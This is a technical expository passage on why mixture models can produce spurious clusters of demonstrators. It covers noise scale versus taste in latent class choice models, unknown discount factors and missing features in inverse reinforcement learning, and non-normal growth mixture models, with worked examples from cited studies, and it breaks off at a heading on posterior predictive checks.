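Market researchers often look for segments of consumers with latent class choice models. These are the one-step version of the mixtures considered so far, with a separate set of rewards, called utilities, for each class. The analyst fits one class, then two, and so on, and usually keeps the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log N,$$

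where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of respondents. Magidson, Eagle and Vermunt (2003), in *New Developments in Latent Class Choice Models*, illustrated this with 1,500 simulated consumers in three segments that differed in brand loyalty and price sensitivity. BIC was lowest at three classes, as it should have been.

The standard model assumes that everyone chooses with the same amount of noise. In 2006, Louviere and Eagle warned a market research conference that choice models therefore mix up preference and scale, their field's name for the inverse of noise, which is β here. Magidson and Vermunt responded at the next conference, in 2007, with scale-adjusted latent classes. Each person belongs to a preference class $k$ and also to a scale class $d$, and chooses option $j$ with probability

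$$P(j \mid k, d) = \frac{\exp(\beta_d\, r_{kj})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(\beta_d\, r_{kj'})},$$

where $\beta_d$ is 1 in one of the scale classes to fix the units.

*An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments* (Magidson, 2018) applied the method to a survey about the principles that should guide health reform. The BIC values imply about 204 respondents. The survey covered 15 principles, including equity, value for money and providing for future generations. Each respondent saw 15 sets of seven or eight principles and picked the most and least important in each set. Flynn, one of the researchers behind the data, had written that people in such studies usually fall into three types, who value equity, efficiency or investment in future health.

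| Preference classes | BIC with one temperature | BIC with three temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,565.7 | 22,165.8 |
| 2 | 21,784.2 | 21,320.9 |
| 3 | 21,404.8 | 20,974.2 |
| 4 | 21,099.5 | 20,730.7 |
| 5 | 20,864.0 | 20,604.2 |
| 6 | 20,715.9 | 20,485.0 |

Allowing for temperature improves the fit at every number of classes, but BIC keeps falling in both columns as classes are added. By the usual rule, the survey has at least six types of respondent with or without the adjustment. Temperature is therefore only one reason the standard method finds so many. Magidson attributes the rest to secondary differences in preference, which are real but too fine to matter for policy.

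The adjustment does change the classes. With one temperature and four classes, one class values quality and value for money, one values quality and equity, and one values people-centred care, prevention and future generations. The remaining class, the largest at 39% of respondents, has hardly any preferences. Its utilities have a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 1.09 to 1.37 in the others. When Magidson set this class's utilities to zero, so that its members chose at random, BIC fell slightly, from 21,099.5 to 21,091.0.

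With three temperatures, three preference classes are enough to capture the same three sets of priorities, and the fourth, indifferent class disappears. The classes hold 39%, 35% and 26% of respondents. The estimated values of β are roughly 1, 0.53 and 0.14, and 31% of respondents have the lowest value. On this reading, the indifferent class consisted of people who shared the others' priorities but answered less consistently.

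The likelihoods support part of this reading. Adding a second temperature to three ordinary classes takes two parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 191, while adding a fourth preference class instead takes 15 parameters and raises it by 193. However, stopping at three preference classes was a judgement. Magidson looked at how much each further class improved the fit, and found a fourth class redundant when comparing the solutions. Five ordinary classes have a lower BIC than three scale-adjusted ones.

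The survey also shows why the proportionality test is not enough by itself. When Magidson fitted three ordinary classes, one of them, with 34% of respondents, was again indifferent. If it were a noisier copy of another class, their utilities would correlate at close to 1. The correlation is about 0.5 with the class that values quality and value for money, and 0.06 with the class that values people-centred care. The indifferent class had probably collected inconsistent respondents of every type, so its utilities were an average across types rather than a multiple of any one type's. Refitting with several temperatures can separate such a group, whereas someone comparing clusters in pairs would probably accept it as genuine.

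### Noisy groups are compatible with almost anything

The check can also fail in the other direction, by merging people who want different things. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, demonstrate this with simulated data. They created two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. One group had weights of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. The other chose more noisily and had weights of 0, 0, 1 and −1, so its members did not care about the first two attributes. Tests rejected the hypothesis that the groups had identical weights (p = 0.0001) but not the hypothesis that their weights were proportional (p = 0.9995, with a scale factor of 0.32).

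This happened because noise makes the estimated weights small relative to their errors. Shrinking the systematic group's weights by 0.32 puts those on the two disputed attributes at about 0.04 and −0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from it in the noisy group's data. An analyst would have concluded that everyone had the same preferences and that half of them were less consistent.

The extreme case is someone who chooses at random. Their weights are all zero, which is what anyone else's weights become when multiplied by zero. In a survey of 318 people about protecting marine life, Davis and colleagues picked out 68 whose answers looked random. The proportionality test did not reject the hypothesis that these people shared the others' preferences (p = 0.08), but the scale factor required to make them match was about 0.00000002.

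A less artificial example comes from a survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations, who ranked reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. A model with one preference class and two scale classes put 75% of them in the noisier class. These respondents' answers showed only that they rejected one particular reason, although the model assigned them the same full ranking of seven reasons as everyone else.

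This makes it less certain that the 31% of health-survey respondents with the lowest β belong to the preference classes the model assigned them to. Their utilities are about a seventh the size of those of the most consistent respondents, so their answers provide little evidence about which class they belong to. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the rescaled weights and their uncertainty for every scale class, not just the most consistent one. For reward clusters, it would also help to simulate a noisy group with different rewards and see how often the test detects the difference.

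### Can scale and taste be separated at all?

More data would help with weak tests, but Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that even unlimited data could not separate scale from taste, at least when both vary randomly from person to person. Choices depend only on the product of the two, so any model that estimates them separately has to rely on assumptions about how each is distributed, and the data cannot confirm the split.

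They illustrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in travel time and cost. A model in which everyone was identical had a log-likelihood of −11,378.7. Letting only the scale vary, so that people differed only in noise, raised it to −10,257.3 with one extra parameter. This doesn't prove that people differ in noise, because letting the weights on time and cost vary independently, with no scale term, raised it further, to −9,663.6. The scale-only model also distorted the trade-off between time and money, lowering the estimated value of an hour of travel time from 37.91 Danish kroner in the simplest model to 8.65.

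Hess and Rose then allowed for both kinds of difference. With normally distributed weights, adding a lognormal scale term improved the log-likelihood by 307. They suspected that the improvement came from the shape of the combined distribution, since the product of a normal and a lognormal variable is more flexible than a normal one. They repeated the comparison with lognormal weights, where the scale term could not add flexibility because a product of lognormals is also lognormal. The improvement fell to 3, which they attributed to simulation error.

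*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) extends the argument to scale-adjusted latent classes. An ordinary latent class model can already represent differences in scale by putting careful and careless respondents with the same preferences in separate classes. Three preference classes with three temperatures are therefore a special case of nine ordinary classes. For the health survey, the scale-adjusted model has 48 parameters, compared with 134 for nine free classes, but it contains no information about noise that the larger model lacks. Its scale parameter captures anything that makes the weights within a class rise and fall together.

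A difference in estimated scale need not be a difference in noise. Hess and Train give the example of households choosing appliances, where those who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. This pattern reflects the households' preferences, but a model with a scale term may describe it as consistency. Hess and Train also define scale as the influence of the factors in the model relative to those left out, so someone with a low β may be choosing very carefully based on something the researcher did not record.

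Not everyone agreed that differences between respondents should be attributed to taste by default. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), by Fiebig and colleagues, which Hess and Rose criticise, starts from the argument that much of the apparent variety in tastes is really a difference in scale. It compares models with and without scale differences on ten data sets. Hess and Train cite later work by Keane and Wasi, also on ten data sets, in which the best kind of model varied from one data set to the next. An analyst therefore can't assume in advance that either explanation is right.

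Part of the check is still valid despite this criticism. The confusion affects the overall size of the rewards but not their ratios, so the data can still show that two groups trade the options off in the same way. By the standard of sameness used here, (4, 2, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) are the same reward function, and merging them is correct whether the second group is careless or just less interested. However, the data do not justify calling that group careless. The merger could still be wrong if the second group is pursuing something the reward function has no term for, since its true reward would then be different.

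Hess and Rose suggest three ways to learn more about scale. Researchers can relate it to measured characteristics of the respondent or the task. They can add other measurements, such as how engaged people were with the survey. They can also use utilities that are not linear in the taste parameters, though this is rarely done. In IRL, planning ahead does not separate reward from temperature, even though $Q^*$ involves a maximum and is not linear in the reward, because multiplying the reward by $c$ still multiplies $Q^*$ by exactly $c$.

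Another option is to change the form of the noise. *Circumventing the problem of the scale* (2009), by Fosgerau and Bierlaire, proposes a model in which the random part of utility multiplies the systematic part instead of adding to it. Doubling all the utilities then has no effect on choices. Across several data sets, this model mostly fitted better than the usual additive one, and in some of them the improvement was larger than that from letting people differ. For a mixture of reward functions, this is a reason to try a different noise rule before believing in additional types.

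### Using anchor labels to fix the units

Work on training chatbots has recently produced a way to obtain the kind of extra measurement that Hess and Rose recommend. Developers fit reward models to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Some of these models give each answer $y$ a mean reward $r(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, to represent disagreement or uncertainty about it. The probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

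$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all these probabilities unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as between reward and temperature.

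They resolve it with anchor labels, which record whether an answer is above each of two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. In practice, this amounts to rating each answer as bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that exceeds 0 in 84% of ratings and 1 in 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that exceeds 0 in 69% of ratings and 1 in 50% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The thresholds let us estimate the mean and standard deviation because they are in the same units as the reward, which comparisons alone don't provide.

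Fang and colleagues estimate a standard deviation for each answer rather than each person, so their method does not directly separate careful people from careless ones. Their anchor labels also came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. To adapt the idea to clusters of demonstrators, a researcher could ask each person to rate a few outcomes as well as act. This would work only if "good" meant the same amount of reward to everyone. If one person's rating thresholds are twice as far apart as another's, and their rewards and noise are also twice as large, the two people's ratings and choices will look the same, and the ambiguity returns.

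## Short-sighted and inattentive demonstrators: varying the discount and the features

A test for proportional clusters will usually miss a difference in patience or attention, because such a difference changes some rewards more than others, whereas a difference in temperature multiplies them all by the same number.

Suppose everyone in a study values a near goal at 1 and a far goal at 2. The near goal is available at once and the far goal is four steps away. To a patient person with discount factor γ = 0.95, the far goal is worth 2 × 0.95⁴, or about 1.63, so this person usually walks to it. To an impatient person with γ = 0.8, it is worth 2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.82, so this person usually chooses the near goal.

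An analyst who fixes γ at 0.95 for everyone can account for the impatient person only by changing a reward. If the near goal stays at 1, the far goal must be worth about 1.01, because 1.01 × 0.95⁴ is also 0.82. Impatience and a lower reward for the far goal then predict exactly the same behaviour. The mixture therefore includes a spurious second type of person who values the far goal half as much as the others do.

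Moving the far goal distinguishes between the explanations. The table shows how often a demonstrator would choose the far goal under each one, using the softmax rule with β = 5.

| Steps to the far goal | Impatient person (γ = 0.8, far goal worth 2) | False type (γ = 0.95, far goal worth 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 44% |
| 2 | 80% | 39% |
| 4 | 29% | 29% |
| 8 | 3% | 16% |

At one step, the far goal is worth 1.6 to the impatient person and 0.96 to the false type, so they prefer different goals. Ten choices split between the goals in the impatient person's proportions would favour the correct explanation by a factor of more than 400. At four steps, no number of choices would favour either explanation.

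A study therefore needs layouts with different delays. The analyst can also fit each layout separately, still with γ = 0.95, and compare the inferred rewards. For the impatient person, the inferred far-goal reward is 1.68 at one step, 1.01 at four and 0.51 at eight. A real preference would give the same reward at every distance, so this steady decline suggests that the assumed γ is too high.

### Why choices alone do not reveal the discount

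This comparison assumes that the far goal is worth the same wherever it is. Without some such assumption, every discount factor fits the data equally well. To see why, take any choice probabilities in which no action has probability zero, pick any γ below 1, and define

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log P(a\mid s), \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The second equation is the Bellman equation rearranged, so $Q$ contains the optimal action values for this reward function and this γ. The softmax rule then reproduces the original probabilities exactly. A different γ gives a different $r$ that also fits perfectly.

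Economists have known a version of this result for decades from dynamic discrete choice models, in which people make repeated choices that affect their later options. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit Rust (1994) with showing that these models are generally not identified, meaning that different parameter values can imply the same behaviour. They also proved that, once the analyst fixes the utility of one reference option, exactly one utility function fits the data for each discount factor. Many researchers therefore assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

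If the reward functions are unrestricted and everyone shares one discount γ, two groups that behave differently in the same environment will get different reward functions at every γ. A sensitivity analysis that varies γ will therefore still put them in separate clusters, even if the groups differ only in patience.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) studies an assumption that helps, called an exclusion restriction, in which something changes people's future payoffs but not their current ones. One of its examples is a regulation that raises a household's future costs but not its current ones. If households respond now, they must care about the future. Moving the far goal works the same way, provided its reward doesn't change.

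Abbring and Daljord prove that, if values close to 1 are ruled out, one exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. Models of people who give extra weight to the immediate present have two discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying both takes at least two restrictions.

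Abbring and Daljord credit Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) with showing that limiting the form of the utility function can also identify the discount factor γ, without an exclusion restriction. Most IRL mixtures limit the form by making reward a weighted sum of a few features. Their data may therefore contain information about γ, but that information is only as reliable as the list of features.

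### Biased demonstrators read as softmax-rational

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much damage a wrong account of planning does. They simulated demonstrators with known rewards and gave them biases by altering the Bellman equation. Lowering the discount factor γ or limiting planning to a few steps makes a demonstrator myopic. Changing the transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads, produces optimism or an illusion of control. Other changes produce loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting, or demonstrators that care only about the best moment of an experience.

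The main tests used 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. Chan and colleagues computed the exact probability of each candidate given the demonstrations, first assuming the correct bias and then assuming the demonstrator followed the softmax rule with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases it left the true reward function with a lower probability than it had before any demonstrations, so ignoring them would have been better.

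One of their gridworlds resembles the example of the near and far goals. It has one reward at the bottom and another at the top. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead considers only the bottom one. A softmax-rational demonstrator would go to the bottom only if the reward there were not much smaller than the one at the top, so an analyst who assumes softmax rationality concludes that the two rewards are similar.

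Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate correction often helps. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming softmax rationality. Mistaking one kind of myopia for the other, such as treating a short planning horizon as a low discount factor, was also much better in many cases. A sensitivity analysis may therefore need only a coarse set of alternatives to expose a false type.

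Short-sighted demonstrators can reveal more about their rewards than far-sighted ones when the analyst models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed. The average log loss, which is lower when the true reward gets a higher probability, was 0.69 for a horizon of three and 1.38 for a horizon of seven, almost the same as the 1.39 expected from guessing among four equally likely rewards.

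Each of these tests used one kind of demonstrator and no clustering. They show that myopia can distort a reward estimate enough to create a false type, but not how often a mixture model would produce one.

### How large the error can be

The most pessimistic result is Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorem on the discount factor, described earlier. It applies to any behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as actions affect what happens next.

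The proof relies on large rewards that cancel at one discount factor but not at another, like the bonus and the later charge at the fork. If the discount is wrong by only 0.01, the charge must be 100 to change the route's value by 1. That is fifty times the far goal's reward in the example of the near and far goals. A short feature list with no term for intermediate steps would exclude such large rewards, but Skalse and Abate note that any such restriction must still allow the true reward function.

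A second theorem covers errors in the transition model when the demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 2 for the first and 0 for the second has the same average as the reverse, but someone who believes the first outcome has a 90% chance would calculate averages of 1.8 and 0.2. As with the discount, even a tiny error in the transition model rules out any useful worst-case guarantee.

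Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a bad case. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any data set there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is almost exactly what the analyst assumes but whose reward parameters are far from the estimate. They construct this demonstrator by adding a narrow spike of probability around each recorded action. They think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the bias has to match the data the analyst happened to collect.

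Their positive result needs two assumptions. A single set of reward parameters $\theta^*$ must fit best, and the true and assumed choice rules must both be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least some amount $c$ as the parameters change. If $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D, \qquad D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

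$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities, which measures how much the two distributions differ. $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. A small error in the discount factor therefore causes at most a small error in the reward.

The constants can be very large. For the impatient person in the example, the bound on $D$ is 120, while the actual divergence at the moment of choice is about 0.08 (with β = 1, as in their model). The assumptions can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid that violates log-concavity because going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that real problems rarely have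 a unique best-fitting reward.

The experiments mostly support the optimistic view. In three gridworlds, demonstrators could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal worth 3. Making them more myopic drew them to the waypoint, and the error in the goal's estimated reward grew smoothly with the error in the choice probabilities. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the assumed behaviour got closer to their real behaviour.

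The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues estimated a single number within a fixed range in each experiment, while Skalse and Abate consider every reward function. A mixture with a few features is closer to the first case, but a small error in the reward can still create a cluster. If a few people have γ = 0.94 and the model uses 0.95, the far goal in the example appears to be worth 1.92 to them instead of 2. With enough data, the mixture will separate these people from the rest. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits how different this false type looks but does not prevent it from appearing.

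### Missing features and uneven attention

When a feature is missing, a mixture model can group people by their circumstances instead of their rewards. Suppose travellers leave a station by a staircase or a longer ramp. Everyone's reward is −1 for the ramp, 0 for the stairs without a suitcase, and −3 for the stairs with one. At β = 2, travellers without suitcases take the stairs 88% of the time, and those with suitcases do so 2% of the time. If the features record only the route, the mixture finds one type that doesn't mind stairs and another that strongly dislikes them. Adding a feature for carrying a suitcase on the stairs lets one reward function describe everyone.

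Repeated observations of the same traveller can reveal the mistake even if nobody recorded the suitcases. If each trajectory has its own label, the traveller will move between clusters from one day to the next. This check doesn't work if each person has a single label or appears only once.

People can also overlook things that the analyst assumes they saw. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the paper's tests on random gridworlds, the median loss of reward from such errors was zero, because the robot usually still found an equally good policy. But some errors lost a lot of reward. In one case, the simulated person considered only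 routes that ended at the goal and so walked through lava, and the robot formed a badly wrong belief about the person's reward.

A robotics study from May 2026 models inattention directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider people who teach a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. A person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass too close to a laptop, despite wanting to avoid it. Their model gives each feature $i$ its own attention level $\beta_i$, under a shared set of reward weights $\theta_i$:

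$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$. The demonstrations depend only on the products $\beta_i\theta_i$, so a person who does not care about the laptop looks the same as one who forgot about it.

In a mixture, differences in attention can create clusters whose weights are not proportional to each other. Suppose two people both give a weight of 1 to avoiding the laptop and 1 to avoiding a bystander. The first has attention levels of 1 for the laptop and 0.1 for the bystander, and the second has the reverse. A model without attention levels assigns them weights of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), as if the first cared mostly about equipment and the second mostly about people.

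Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. When the researchers fit the reward, they assume high attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and low attention to it in the original ones.

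The test used 12 people and a real robot arm. Everyone heard the same four objectives, so the intended reward was the same for all of them. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned.

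Much of this advantage came from the attention model. When all demonstrations and features were weighted equally, the result for the named-feature condition fell from 0.021 to −0.017. When attention weighting was used in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The comparison within the named-feature condition is more informative for clustering, because only the assumption about attention changed while the people and demonstrations stayed the same.

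### A grid over discounts and features

A sensitivity analysis can test for these problems together. Each point on the grid combines an assumption about discounting with a list of features. The discount assumptions should include some in which people differ:

$$P(a\mid s,k,d) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a;\,r_k,\gamma_d)\big).$$

Here each demonstrator has a reward label $k$ and a separate discount label $d$, much as respondents in the health survey had separate classes for preference and scale. Only the reward labels count as types. The procedure is as follows:

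1. Choose discount factors that cover the plausible range. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is a rough planning horizon, so 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 correspond to 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps. Use each value for everyone, then let demonstrators differ.
2. Choose the feature lists. Start with the original, add each recorded circumstance that might matter, and also try removing each feature in turn.
3. Refit the mixture at every grid point from several random starts. Record the number of clusters, their members, their rewards and the BIC.
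4. Compare each clustering with the original one. Also compare repeated runs at the same grid point, to see how much the results vary when no assumption changes.

The adjusted Rand index, which Katupilla and Lakshminath used to score clusters against the true types, can also measure the agreement between two fits. It is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{M-E},$$

where $S$ is the number of pairs of demonstrators that share a cluster in both fits, $E$ is the number expected by chance given the cluster sizes, and $M$ is the average number of pairs that share a cluster in each fit. Suppose one fit divides 20 people into two groups of ten, and another moves two of them from the first group to the second. Then $S = 74$, $E = 44.5$ and $M = 92$, so the index is 0.62. It drops to 0, the same score as for random sorting, if the second fit puts everyone in one cluster, so the analyst should read the index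 alongside the number of clusters.

If two clusters merge, the grid point where they merge suggests the cause. Suppose everyone has γ = 0.8, but the far goal was one step away for half the people and four steps away for the other half. With γ fixed at 0.95, the far goal seems to be worth 1.68 to the first half and 1.01 to the second, so the model splits them by layout. Setting γ to 0.8 for everyone merges them. If people in the same layout differ in patience, no shared γ will merge the clusters, but letting demonstrators have different discounts will. A merger after adding a feature suggests a difference in circumstances. The merged model must still fit about as well as the original, after the penalty for extra parameters, because a model can also lose a cluster by describing the data badly.

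Clusters that persist have been tested only against the alternatives on the grid, and their estimated rewards may still change. Suppose the far goal is four steps away. When γ = 0.95, the patient people appear to value it at 2 and the impatient people at 1.01. When γ = 0.8, those values become 3.98 and 2. The clusters have the same members in both cases, but the impatient group appears to value the two goals almost equally only when γ = 0.95.

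Sometimes the number of clusters stays the same while their members change. If the index is well below its level for repeated runs, the analyst should not describe individuals by their cluster, even if every fit produces three clusters. The analyst can also check what the people who changed clusters have in common. If most of them saw the same layout or carried a suitcase, the original clusters probably reflected that circumstance.

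### Explaining away real differences

One objection is that a flexible enough behavioural model will make any type disappear. Suppose two people both have γ = 0.95 but value the far goal differently, at 2 and 1.01. A model that lets discounts vary could assign the second person γ = 0.8 and merge the two into one type. When the far goal is four steps away, this incorrect explanation fits their behaviour as well as the correct one.

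Letting attention levels vary freely makes the problem worse, because whenever the clusters' feature weights have the same signs, some choice of attention levels will reproduce them from one shared reward function. The weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) could belong to two people with the same values who each neglect a different feature, or to two attentive people with different values. If the clusters merge under this model, that is therefore no evidence that the types were spurious.

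Data can contradict some flexible models, although the objection is right about models that can fit anything. Giving each person one discount factor under a shared reward adds only one number per person, which must fit their behaviour in every situation. At one step, the person who really values the far goal at 1.01 chooses it 44% of the time, while the merged model predicts 95%. Abbring and Daljord make the same point about exclusion restrictions. Without further restrictions, no data on choices and states could refute the economists' models, but with exclusion restrictions such data could.

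In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show how many combinations of discounts a shared reward can rule out. They simulated experts with the same reward function and different discounts, then searched for combinations that could reproduce the experts' behaviour under some shared reward. With three experts and a grid spacing of 0.01, only the true discounts worked in all three test environments, one of which offered a small reward nearby and a large one far away. When they repeated the search with two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discounts worked, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions transferred poorly to new tasks.

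Merging clusters is therefore more convincing when one reward function with different discounts can describe three or more of them than when it can describe only two. However, this test used the experts' exact choice probabilities. Yao and colleagues note that their practical algorithm matches behaviour only approximately, so more combinations pass.

When the existing data fit both explanations, the analyst needs other evidence. A separate task with known rewards and varied delays could measure each person's patience. To test attention, the analyst can name the feature and ask for new demonstrations, as Merker and colleagues' robot did. Someone who still passes close to the laptop after being reminded of it is more likely to be indifferent to it. Without such evidence, the analyst should report both explanations. A mixture of reward functions has to handle the case in which rewards and planning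 horizons both vary, which Yao and colleagues leave to future work.

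## Growth curves in psychology: posterior predictive checks and their limits

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Because this requires no list of alternatives, it can reveal faults that nobody suspected, whereas a grid of discounts and features can reveal only the errors that the analyst thought to include. Psychologists have argued since 2003 about whether checks on a fitted mixture of growth curves can tell real groups of people from artefacts, and most of their argument also applies to clusters of demonstrators.

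### Several classes from one skewed population

A growth mixture model describes repeated measurements, such as children's reading scores from kindergarten to fifth grade. In the simplest version, child $i$ has a starting level $a_i$ and a rate of change $b_i$, and the score at time $t$ is

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_i t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Each child also belongs to a hidden class with its own average level and rate. Within a class, the levels, rates and errors $\varepsilon_{it}$ all follow normal distributions. This normality assumption is fixed, like the shared softmax rule in a mixture of reward functions. If it is false, the model can adapt only by moving the classes or adding new ones.

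In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated repeated measures from a single non-normal population and compared models with one class and with several. The models with several classes appeared best, although there was only one group. Liu (2011), in *Using Latent Profile Models and Unstructured Growth Mixture Models*, states the result more strongly, saying that with non-normal data several classes always fit better than one, whether or not the population contains groups. Even mild departures from normality can produce many artificial classes. Bauer and Curran also warned that the estimates within such classes are largely uninterpretable, and that real relationships with predictors may disappear and false ones appear.

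Suppose children's yearly gains in reading score follow a gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale 1, which has a single hump and a long right tail. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The skewness, which measures lopsidedness, is 1, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 1.5. Both would be 0 for a normal distribution, so one normal class cannot match them. A mixture of two normal classes matches all four numbers if 90.8% of children gain 3.55 points on average, the other 9.2% gain 8.45, and the standard deviation in each class is 1.41. An analyst might then report a small group of gifted readers even though there is only one population.

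### Muthén's reply

Bengt Muthén, who had introduced growth mixture models with Shedden in 1999, replied to Bauer and Curran's paper the year it appeared. He proposed testing whether the skewness and kurtosis of the data match those the fitted model implies, and checking the classes against theory and outside variables. Bauer and Curran answered that these checks may not distinguish a population with real groups from a single population with an unusually shaped distribution.

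The reading example supports their answer for skewness and kurtosis, since the two false classes match both exactly. The number of negative gains might be a better statistic to check. No child in the gamma population has a negative gain, whereas the two-class model predicts one in about 0.5% of children. If that model were true, a sample of 1,000 children would contain no negative gains only 0.4% of the time, so their absence would count against it. A sample of 200 would contain none a third of the time. But the check shows only that the shape is wrong, not that there are too many classes, so an analyst could also respond by adding a third class.

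Muthén returned to the subject in 2009 in *Normality assumption in mixed models*, a thread on the forum of the statistics program Mplus. He called Bauer and Curran's point "a good warning" but thought that others had overstated it, and that it might push researchers towards single-class models with distorted results. In his view, good fit never shows that classes are meaningful, so researchers have to argue for them on other grounds. In antidepressant trials, for example, he found two classes among patients on placebo, one that did not improve and one that improved along the curve that theory predicts for a placebo response. In a study of mathematics achievement, the class that did poorly had a much higher rate of later dropout from high school.

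The placebo example is stronger than the dropout example, because theory had predicted a particular curve. If achievement varied continuously and the risk of dropout fell steadily as achievement rose, any division into a low and a high class would produce different dropout rates. A harder test would check whether dropout still depends on achievement within each class, after allowing for uncertainty about who belongs in which class. Outside variables pose the same problem for reward clusters. If a model wrongly describes impatient people as caring little about a distant goal, those people may well have smaller savings. That would be evidence that they differ from other people, but not that they want different things.

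### Classes as bars in a histogram

Some researchers use these models without assuming that the classes are real. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012), in *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations*, discuss a related model in which everyone in a class has the same underlying curve. Its classes can approximate continuous differences between people, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth distribution. Earlier simulations had shown that three to six classes can recover the mean and variance of such differences well, at least in large samples where people differ in only one or two ways.

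The shapes of the fitted curves do not show whether people belong to distinct groups or vary continuously. When people differ continuously in starting level alone, the class curves lie stacked above each other. When they also differ in rate of change, the curves can cross. Sterba and colleagues show that when people differ in curvature as well, the classes look qualitatively different from one another. They illustrate the method on real data about children's behaviour problems, using six classes with labels such as "chronic", "low-stable" and "high declining". Continuous variation could produce the same set of curves, even though the labels suggest distinct kinds of children. Similarly, if demonstrators' reward weights vary continuously, a mixture may divide them into several clusters. These clusters are not spurious by the definition used here, since the rewards really differ, but we cannot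 infer from their number how many types exist.

*Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out that researchers use the same fit statistics to choose the number of classes whether they are looking for real groups or approximating an oddly shaped distribution. The bootstrap likelihood ratio test, which compares the improvement from an extra class with the improvement it brings in simulated data, also can't distinguish the two cases if the simulations assume the wrong shape.

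Liu lists several remedies that change the model. One replaces the normal distribution within each class with a skewed one. Another lets each meaningful class contain further classes that only describe its shape. The second remedy is useful for reward clusters too, because researchers can keep a component that improves the fit without treating it as a type of person.

### How to compute a posterior predictive check

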